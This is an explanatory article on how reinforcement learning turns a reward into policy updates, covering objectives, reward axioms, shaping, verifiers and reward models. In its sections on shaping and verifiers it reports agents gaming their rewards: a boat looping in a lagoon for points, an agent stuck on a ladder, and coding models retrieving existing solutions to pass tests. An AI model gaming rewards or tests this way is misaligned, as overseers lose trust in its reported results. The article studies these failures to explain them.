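# How reinforcement learning turns an objective into policy updates, and what "maximised" means in practice

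## The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used the method to control robots, to play Go and the video game Dota, and, at scale since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, to train large language models. The usual short description is that the program learns to "maximise reward". That phrase can refer to several quantities, and a few terms are needed to tell them apart.

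### Agent, environment and policy

The *agent* is whatever selects the actions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and joints. It also includes the calculation of the robot's reward, even when that runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward sets the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it. An agent doesn't need plans or wishes, so a rule that picks between two buttons would qualify.

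One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, and this simplified example has only two, battery high and battery low. (If the agent sees only part of the situation, that part is called an *observation*.) An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. A *reward* is the number that follows an action. The robot gets +1 for each can, −3 if its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 otherwise.

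The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to recharge with probability 0.9 and search with probability 0.1 when the battery is low. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*, written together as θ. Training changes the policy by changing θ.

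A *trajectory* is one complete run of states, actions and rewards; *episode* and *rollout* mean the same thing. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the robot starts with a full battery, searches and finds two cans (+2), searches again on a low battery and runs out of power (−3), then waits after its rescue and receives a can (+1). The return is 0. If it had recharged after the first search (0) and then found two more cans (+2), the return would have been 4. Searching gave the highest immediate reward at the first step but lowered the return at the second, which is why training uses returns and not only the reward that comes straight after an action.

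Researchers call a problem with these parts a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

### The objective

A single return says little about a policy, because chance enters at several points: where the run starts, how the environment responds and which action the policy happens to draw. The *objective* averages over all of it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial called Spinning Up, defines it as the expected return, "expected" being the statistician's word for a probability-weighted average:

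$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) its return, and π_θ the policy with parameters θ. The formula multiplies the return of each trajectory the policy could produce by that trajectory's probability, then adds up the results.

Strip the can robot down to one decision. It stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a kitchen with ten empty cans, the right one to a bare storeroom, and a counter in the bin pays out a reward equal to the number of cans when the trip ends. A policy that turns left with probability 0.3 earns 10 with that probability and otherwise 0, so

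J = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

If the probability of going to the kitchen rises to 0.6, J becomes 6. The return is still 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the storeroom. Training can't change these returns and can only make trajectories with higher returns more likely. Because J is an average, a policy that collected exactly three cans on every trip would have the same J as the first policy, whose return is always either 10 or 0.

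A policy network gives each action a raw score, which can be any number. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the robot's policy has a single parameter θ, which is the score for "left", and the score for "right" is fixed at 0. The probability of left is then e^θ / (e^θ + 1), and θ = −0.847 gives 0.3.

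The *gradient* of J consists of one number per parameter, giving how fast J rises as that parameter increases. Together, these numbers give the direction in which J rises most steeply. With one parameter, the gradient is just a slope. For the robot, the slope is 10 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of turning left, so it starts at 2.1. An update multiplies the gradient by the *learning rate* and adds the result to the parameters. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises θ from −0.847 to −0.637, the probability of left from 0.30 to about 0.35, and J from 3 to 3.46. After six such updates, J is above 6. The slope is accurate only near the current θ, so a very high learning rate can move θ to a point where that slope may no longer apply.

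The robot's slope is easy to calculate because the whole problem can be written in one line. Nobody can write out J for a real network, so training has to estimate the policy gradient from sampled trajectories.

### Five things that share one name

In loose talk "the reward", "the objective" and "the goal" stand in for each other. The fork keeps them apart.

| Term | At the fork |
|---|---|
| Designer's goal | An office with no empty cans lying about |
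| Reward function | The rule "at the end of a trip, pay the number of cans in the bin" |
| Reward value | 10, after one particular trip to the kitchen |
| Objective | J = 3, the average over the trips the present policy would make |
| Loss | 3.61, a figure the training software computes from one batch of ten trips |

The goal exists only in the designer's head or in a document, and the training procedure has no access to it. The reward function is the designer's attempt to express the goal in a form that a machine can compute, and it may not match the goal. The counter would still give a reward of 10 if the ten cans in the kitchen were full and meant for the afternoon's party. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a user can misspecify the reward function, and an agent that maximises it may then do something the user did not want.

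A reward value is the reward function's output on one occasion, so it can be high by luck. For example, a policy that turns left once in a hundred trips will occasionally receive a reward of 10, but its expected return J is still 0.1.

The loss is the most confusing part, because in other kinds of machine learning it measures how badly the model is doing, and here it does not. Standard training software minimises things, so engineers give it a quantity whose gradient points the opposite way from the gradient of J. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same tutorial, gives code for the simplest version, which multiplies the logarithm of the probability of each action in the batch by the return of that run, averages the results, and puts a minus sign in front. Suppose ten trips include exactly three left turns. The seven trips to the storeroom have return 0 and contribute nothing, so the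 loss is −(3 × 10 × ln 0.3) / 10 = 3.61. Its slope in θ is −2.1, which is the slope of J with its sign reversed.

The value of the loss, however, is close to meaningless. After the first update, J has risen from 3 to 3.46, and the loss on the old ten trips has fallen to 3.19. But a typical fresh batch from the improved policy contains more left turns, and its loss is about 3.67, higher than before training. The loss is 0 both for a robot that always turns left and for one that never does. OpenAI's tutorial explains that an ordinary loss is computed on a fixed set of data, whereas here the data come from the policy itself and change with every update. The two gradients match only at the parameters that generated the batch. The tutorial warns that driving the loss down on one batch can wreck the policy, and advises watching the average return instead.

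In the same code, the policy network receives only the observation as input, and the return enters afterwards as a weight in the loss. At the fork, the robot's network never receives the number 10, which only determines how far θ moves.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches this process to the vocabulary above. The prompt is the starting state. Each token is an action, and the next state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The response is the trajectory, which ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Typically only the finished response earns a reward, and every token before the last gets 0. Unlike with robots and most games, the environment adds no randomness, because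 appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. All the randomness comes from the policy.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a language model's softmax output is already a policy because it gives a probability for every possible next token, so no separate policy network is needed. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

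Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the objective for this case as the average reward over prompts and responses. Written out as a sum, that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

where x is a prompt, D the distribution that prompts come from, D(x) the probability of drawing that prompt, y a response and R(x, y) its reward. It is the can robot's calculation with different letters: each reward times its probability, all added up. Let the prompt be "What is 17 × 6?" and let a verifier, a program that checks the answer, return 1 for 102 and 0 for anything else. A model that gets it right in 30% of its attempts has J = 0.3 on that prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the success rate. Han and Hu add that no one can calculate J exactly, since D is unknown and the possible responses are far too many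 to list. Every figure for J that an engineer sees during training is an estimate from samples.

What counts as one action is partly a matter of convenience. Murphy also describes the single-prompt case with the entire response as one action, which makes it a problem with one state, one choice and one reward, much like the fork. J is the same either way. This simplification no longer works when the model searches the web, runs code or talks to a user in the middle of a task, because part of the text in the state then comes from outside and may vary from run to run, so the environment is again a source of chance.

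### An average over which situations?

Both versions of the formula contain a distribution that comes from the designer or the data, over starting states for a robot or prompts for a language model. J weights each situation by how often it appears in training. If J is a success rate, it is 0.6 both for a model that solves every problem six times in ten and for one that always solves the easier 60% of problems and never solves the rest.

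Situations outside the distribution have no weight in J. If the can robot trains at the fork until it turns left every time, J reaches 10, the highest value possible there. In a building where the kitchen is on the right, the robot will collect nothing, but it would still be correct to say that training maximised J, because J is an average over the first building and stays at 10. Murphy gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, so that the agent has to learn something that works across levels instead of overfitting to one. That widens the distribution, but how the policy behaves outside the wider distribution still depends on how it generalises.

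J is also calculated for a policy that draws its actions at random, as it does in training. A robot that turns left with probability 0.3 has J = 3. If its owner sets it to always take the most probable action, it goes right every time and brings back nothing. If the probability of turning left were 0.6, the robot would bring back ten cans on every trip under the same setting.

For reasons like these, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training reward formally separate from the evaluation score, which uses its own set of questions and may sample responses differently. In an extreme case of the gap between the two, the researchers took a partly trained version of the open language model OLMo-2 and trained it on arithmetic with a coin flip in place of the verifier, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn a reward. Every policy has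 the same J under that reward function, one half, so no update can raise it. Yet over 16 runs of 500 updates each, on responses the model had produced before training began, its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 13.5% to about 27% on average, and to 57% in the best run. An increase in J cannot explain these gains, which Mao and colleagues attribute to abilities that the model already had but did not reliably use, and that chance updates could bring out.

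## How an objective scores progress towards a goal

A useful reward function gives a higher J to the policies that the designer would prefer. Replacing the verifier with a coin flip gives every policy the same J, so the reward expresses no goal. Whether a useful reward function exists depends on the designer's preferences.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed what is now called the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. This seems more plausible for a robot that only collects cans than for one that should also keep quiet, avoid breaking dishes and never hurt anyone.

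Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved when the reward hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A *Markov* reward function (one that depends only on the latest step) and a discount (which can make later rewards count for less) can represent these preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms.

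| Axiom | In plain words | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | "Justice and mercy can't be compared" |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Kitchen over lobby, lobby over storeroom, storeroom over kitchen |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B leaves their order unchanged | "As many cans as possible, but on average at most one broken cup per trip" |
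| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | "No number of cans is worth any risk of injuring someone" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | "Turn left at one fork and right at the other, in either order" |

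The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that each history can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. This is enough to define a kind of reward, since the designer could set the reward at each step to the change in utility. Calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened so far, but the fifth axiom removes this requirement.

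An ordinary request, such as limiting broken cups, can violate independence. Policy A collects 5 cans and breaks 1 cup per trip, while policy B collects 10 cans and breaks 2. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If the robot instead stays in its dock on a randomly chosen half of all trips, A averages 2.5 cans and half a cup per trip, and B averages 5 cans and one cup. Both are now within the limit, so the designer prefers B. The preference has reversed even though both policies changed in the same way. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general, where the task is to maximise one total while keeping another within bounds.

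Continuity fails for the designer who accepts no risk of injury, however many cans are offered. This designer prefers eleven cans to ten, and ten to an injury. A gamble that yields eleven cans with probability 0.999999 and otherwise an injury is still worse than a certain ten. It becomes better only when the probability of eleven cans is 1, so no such gamble is exactly as good as ten cans. Any ordinary reward function would give the injury a finite penalty, so some number of cans would make up for the risk.

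In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether designers should accept the axioms so readily. They point out that completeness leaves no room for values that can't be compared, and ask what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast. They add that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. A reward function can still represent a preference for a guaranteed three cans over a 30% chance of ten, for instance if the reward is the square root of the number of cans (1.73 against an average of 0.95). But many people care far more about raising their chance of a prize from 99% to 100% than from 10% to 11%, and no reward function can represent that preference, because both improvements raise the expected reward by the same amount.

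### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The two forks in the last row of the table are based on an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proved that for some tasks no Markov reward function exists. A robot passes two forks and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. The reward may depend on the fork and the turn, but not on what the robot did earlier.

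There are four routes: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The two mixed routes together contain each possible turn at each fork once, and so do the two unmixed routes. The two pairs therefore have the same combined return. If both mixed routes earn the maximum, say 10 each, the unmixed routes must also total 20. Neither can earn more than 10, so both earn exactly 10, and the reward function doesn't distinguish the wanted routes from the unwanted ones.

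The difficulty disappears if the state at the second fork includes the first turn, because the designer can then give a reward of 10 for a second turn that differs from the first. Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends partly on what the state contains. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so a reward for the finished response can easily depend on how its beginning and end fit together.

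To check how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward function, though random tasks may be odder than the ones people want done. Their algorithm is more useful to a designer, because it either constructs a suitable reward function for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function.

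### One number or several

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective rather than a single number.

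Silver and his co-authors had anticipated part of this, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting misses some good compromises. For example, the robot might have three policies to choose from. The first scores 10 for cans and 0 for quietness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4 overall, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third policy, even if the owner likes it best.

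A single reward can still select it if each run ends with a reward equal to the smaller of the two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. So this argument counts against weighted sums more than against single rewards. Vamplew and colleagues' other example, a strict order of priority in which safety always comes first and cans only break ties, is harder to express as a single reward. In general, no single number can represent that order, because it violates continuity, as do the preferences of the designer who accepts no risk of injury.

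Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more preferences than one can, but note that each of the extra preferences violates at least one axiom. It is still disputed whether such preferences are confused or reasonable. Limits on average breakage and absolute priorities for safety are ordinary engineering requirements, so they are hard to dismiss as confused. A designer who trains with a single reward has to replace them with fixed penalties.

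An objective gives no weight to anything its designer leaves out. To illustrate how much ability a simple reward could produce, Silver and his co-authors imagined an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns about tides, builds tools and perhaps founds a pebble company. Vamplew and colleagues compared the example to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

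### Discounting

The return can also weight early and late rewards differently. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it, so a reward r after k steps is worth γᵏ × r. Suppose the robot can have a reward of 2 after one step or a reward of 10 after 20 steps, but not both.

| Discount factor | 2 after one step | 10 after 20 steps |
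|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.98 | 8.18 |

With the same two rewards, the best policy takes the 2 at γ = 0.9 and waits for the 10 at γ = 0.99. The switch comes at about γ = 0.919. A robot that takes the 2 at γ = 0.9 has found the best policy under its objective, though an observer might conclude that it has failed to learn about the 10.

γ can be thought of as the chance that a run continues after each step. At γ = 0.9 a run would last ten steps on average, and at γ = 0.99 it would last a hundred. A reward loses half its weight if it is delayed by about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which works if every run ends but can make the return infinite if runs go on for ever.

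The discount γ is part of the goal. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, both the reward function and the discount follow from the designer's preferences, and the discount may differ from one step to the next. A single fixed γ can't represent every set of preferences that satisfies the theorem's axioms.

### Paying for the result or for steps on the way

The designer could reward only the finished job. Such a reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't restrict how the robot does the job. But an untrained policy may never earn it. If the route to the bin passes 20 forks and the robot turns at random, only about one run in a million gets there. Every other run earns 0, whether it took 19 correct turns or went wrong at the first fork. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) gives this long wait for information as the reason for adding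 more frequent rewards.

A *dense* reward also gives credit for intermediate results. With a bonus after the fifth fork, one random run in 32 receives some reward, and training can begin from those runs. This causes problems when the agent can collect the same bonus more than once.

Suppose a delivery to the bin pays 10 and ends the run. The designer adds +1 for each time the gripper closes on a can, since the robot has to pick a can up before it can deliver it. The robot now stands in the kitchen with a can in its gripper, ten steps from the bin, and γ is 0.99. Delivering the can is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰ = 9.04. But the robot could also put the can down and pick it up again, which takes five steps and earns 1, and then keep doing so for ever:

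$$0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} + \dots = \frac{0.99^{5}}{1 - 0.99^{5}} \approx 19.4$$

That is more than the delivery would be worth even if the robot received the bin's reward of 10 immediately. Delivering never becomes the better choice, because the robot faces the same comparison after each pick-up. With a known time limit, it would still put off the delivery until the last possible moment. In this example, a bonus below about 0.47 would make immediate delivery the best policy again, but a designer would have to know about the loop in advance to calculate that threshold.

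*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it still scored about 20% more than human players.

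The agent's score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so further training on that score would not have favoured finishing the race. But the result doesn't prove that staying in the lagoon was the best possible strategy.

Designers had made this kind of mistake before. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each circle it earned rewards while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away from it.

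### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to do it without creating loops that an agent can repeat to gain reward. Klassen (2016) introduces the idea with a simplified bicycle example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a seminar presentation of their paper. Every ordinary step earns −1, and the final step to the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip earns −2, as it did before shaping.

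The general method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. The agent thus receives a reward for moving to a better state and has to give it back when it leaves. Over a run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted additions are

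$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in a run of any length N, which leaves

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the run started, so no action can change it. If the term for the final state is zero, the return of every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

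The can robot's bonus is easy to fix this way. We can set the potential to 1 while the robot holds a can and 0 otherwise, so that picking up a can earns 0.99 and putting it down earns −1. Starting with the can in its gripper, the robot now gets 9.04 − 1 = 8.04 for delivering it and 0 − 1 = −1 for putting it down and picking it up forever. The difference is 9.04, the same as with no bonus. A robot that has never found the bin still gets an early reward for its first pick-up.

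The shaping term for the final state needs more care than it first received. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two states where a run can end. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of 0, at γ = 0.9, the shaped return is 900 for the ending with no reward and 109 for the ending with a reward of 100, so shaping reverses their order. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if a time limit cut the run off. A state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

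If a run never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that the final term shrinks to zero. Without discounting, the theorem as Klassen presents it also assumes that every policy is certain to eventually reach a final state, after which there is no more reward. The designer has to use the same γ in the shaping term as in the return, or the potentials won't cancel.

Shaping does not change the order of policies, so it can only help the agent learn faster. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) were exactly the return that the best policy would get from s onwards, the best return in the shaped problem would be zero from every state. The agent could then judge each action by its immediate shaped reward. A designer who knew those returns would hardly need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can speed up learning. For a simple grid, Ng and his co-authors used the distance to the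 goal, adjusted for the one move in five that goes in a random direction.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common algorithms that store an estimate of the return for each action in each state, this kind of shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. For methods that follow the gradient of J, shaping leaves the exact gradient unchanged when the final term in the formula for the shaped return is zero. Shaping then lowers J by the average potential of the starting states, which doesn't depend on θ. Gradient estimates from samples can still become more or less noisy.

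### Means rewarded as ends

Potential-based shaping rewards a change of state. If a designer instead rewards the agent for being in a promising state, a small mistake can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how small the mistake can be. The paper distinguishes a *terminal goal*, which a person wants for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which the person wants only because it leads to a terminal goal.

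In the example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can try to move to the instrumental goal, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. Each step at the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1. One more move takes the agent to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The measure of success is the average reward per step over an endless run.

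Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average, with 98 in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of M. Under this faulty reward, an agent that completes full cycles earns 105 per cycle, or 1.05 per step, but an agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. Under the true reward, the agent that stops there loses 1 per step, the worst result possible. Any mistaken reward above about 1.01 would make staying there the best policy under the faulty reward.

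Marklund and colleagues proved a more general result for this environment, about faulty reward functions that mix a fixed share of each state's *value* into the true reward. A state's value is roughly the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, and it is high at the instrumental goal because the prize is one move away. However small the share, the worst policy becomes the best one under the faulty reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

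They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to the mistake. The agent can't visit the high-reward states often, and it can repeatedly visit, or never leave, other states that have high value but low reward. The boat race has both properties, since a boat can finish a race only once but can hit the targets many times. If the agent could return to the terminal goal as easily as to the instrumental goal, a small bonus for reaching the instrumental goal would do little harm.

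The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect their definition of the mistake to be too strict for most real cases. They point to a real agent that behaved the same way. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going to the key.

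A learned reward can acquire this fault because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or dislike it but care about her health. A system can't distinguish these reasons from the choice alone. If it treats the choice as a sign of her taste, it will cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. The researchers proved that a common method of learning rewards from comparisons can learn the value function instead of the reward if people judge single steps by where those steps lead.

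Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers not to use the reward to teach an agent how to reach its goal, since the agent may find a way to achieve the sub-goals without reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping is the exception. In the three-state example, a designer could use the same value function as a potential, Φ. An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would then earn −1 + Φ − Φ = −1 per step and would have no reason to remain.

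### A bad objective or a failed search

An agent that never gets past a sub-goal may have found the best policy for a badly written objective, or its training may have failed. We can find out by comparing the return from the agent's behaviour with the return from reaching the goal, using the same reward function and discount as in training.

If the kitchen robot with its original +1 bonus never delivers the can, whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, picking up the same can for ever is worth 19.4 and delivering it is worth 9.04. A robot that never delivers has maximised its objective, and better training would only make it do so more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. At γ = 0.9, the same loop is worth 1.44 and delivery is worth 3.49. The objective already favours delivery, so training has failed to find the better policy, perhaps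 because the robot's early runs seldom reached the bin.

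## How reward values are produced

The can robot's designer could write its reward by hand because a sensor can count cans. No sensor can measure whether a proof is correct or an email is helpful, so developers of language models also use programs that check answers, neural networks trained on comparisons, and other language models as graders.

| Source | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
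|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written function | Measurements such as positions, scores or word counts | A formula | Any number |
| Verifier | The response, with a reference answer or a set of tests | Whether the answer matches or the tests pass | Usually 0 or 1 |
| Reward model | The prompt and the response | A prediction of how the response would fare in comparisons | Any number, with no fixed zero |
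| Language-model grader | The prompt, the response and written criteria | A judgement on each criterion | A share of criteria met, an overall mark, or 0 or 1 |

### Functions written by hand

In robotics and games, a hand-written reward is usually a short program that reads the state of a simulation. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), AI agents write these programs. They start with a file that always returns zero, from which a policy can't learn, and submit several candidates at a time. The system then trains a policy on each candidate with the same budget. It measures success separately from the candidates' rewards, because a program could multiply all its rewards by a thousand without improving the policy's behaviour.

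Rewards for text can be just as simple. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language models to play games and complete tasks, gives +10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for an unclear ending. It also subtracts 0.5 for an invalid action and penalises using more than half of the permitted length.

A reward calculated by a formula depends only on the features the formula measures. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) has four terms. It favours answers of up to 50 words, a varied vocabulary and at least one sentence-ending punctuation mark, and it penalises answers shorter than five words. Changing "raise the dose" to "lower the dose" would normally leave all four terms unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that the reward does not measure medical correctness, so the model's accuracy has to come from earlier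 training.

### Verifiers

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes verifiers for mathematics and code. For a maths problem, the verifier takes the last boxed expression in the response, converts it and the reference answer to a standard form, and compares them. Otherwise, ½ could be marked wrong when the reference answer is 0.5. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the first block of code on 20 tests drawn at random from those available. The program must pass all 20, with a limit of 4 seconds and 300 MB of memory per test.

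A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false pass*) or reject a right one (a *false failure*). For example, if a program fails one of 100 available tests and the verifier runs a random 20, there is an 80% chance that the verifier skips the failing test and gives the program full credit.

Suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, and the model is right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. That is very close to the true success rate, yet 23% of the rewarded answers are wrong. In general, if p is the success rate, f the rate of false passes and g the rate of false failures, then

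$$\text{average reward} = f + (1 - f - g)\,p$$

As long as f + g is below 1, the average reward still rises with p. If a coin flip decides the reward, f and g are both 0.5, and the average reward doesn't depend on p. Random errors therefore weaken the reward signal without reversing it. Errors that always favour the same kind of wrong answer are more dangerous, because a policy can raise its reward by giving more answers of that kind.

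The reference answer may also be wrong. Mistral's developers sampled 16 responses to each maths problem and removed problems where most responses agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. They also rewrote multiple-choice questions, because a guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. They started with 699,000 problems and kept the 501,000 that were complete and checkable by a program. Removing those that were too easy, unsolved or suspect left 38,000.

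Verifiers are harder to build for ordinary software work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an attempt by the Qwen Team, Alibaba's language-model developers. Their pipeline starts from past changes to public software that fixed a reported problem. It separates each fix from the tests that came with it, restores the old code, and gives the problem to the model. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

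Tests that meet this condition can still be unfair. Some required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original fix, and some instructions referred to private discussions that the model couldn't read. The team built an AI judge to find such tasks and compared its judgments with human labels. The judge's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, reached 95% on whether the instructions were clear but only 81% on whether the tests matched them. Tasks that a model had never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a success rate of zero may mean that the verifier is bad, not that the problem is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

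Another difficulty is that tests check only the final code. In 4.3% of the trajectories that the Qwen Team analysed, the model had retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. These trajectories passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor that checks the model's commands, network requests and edits, and lowers the reward when they match a known shortcut. On average across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. But the same monitor was used to classify the passes, so these figures miss any shortcut it doesn't detect.

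### Reward models

An email or a poem has no reference answer, but people can say which of two versions they prefer. A *reward model* turns such choices into a score. It is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

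This is the softmax function applied to two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

The training data consist of pairs in which someone has chosen one response and rejected the other. The loss for each pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

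Each update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The slope is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Unlike the policy's loss, this loss measures error, so a lower value means a better fit.

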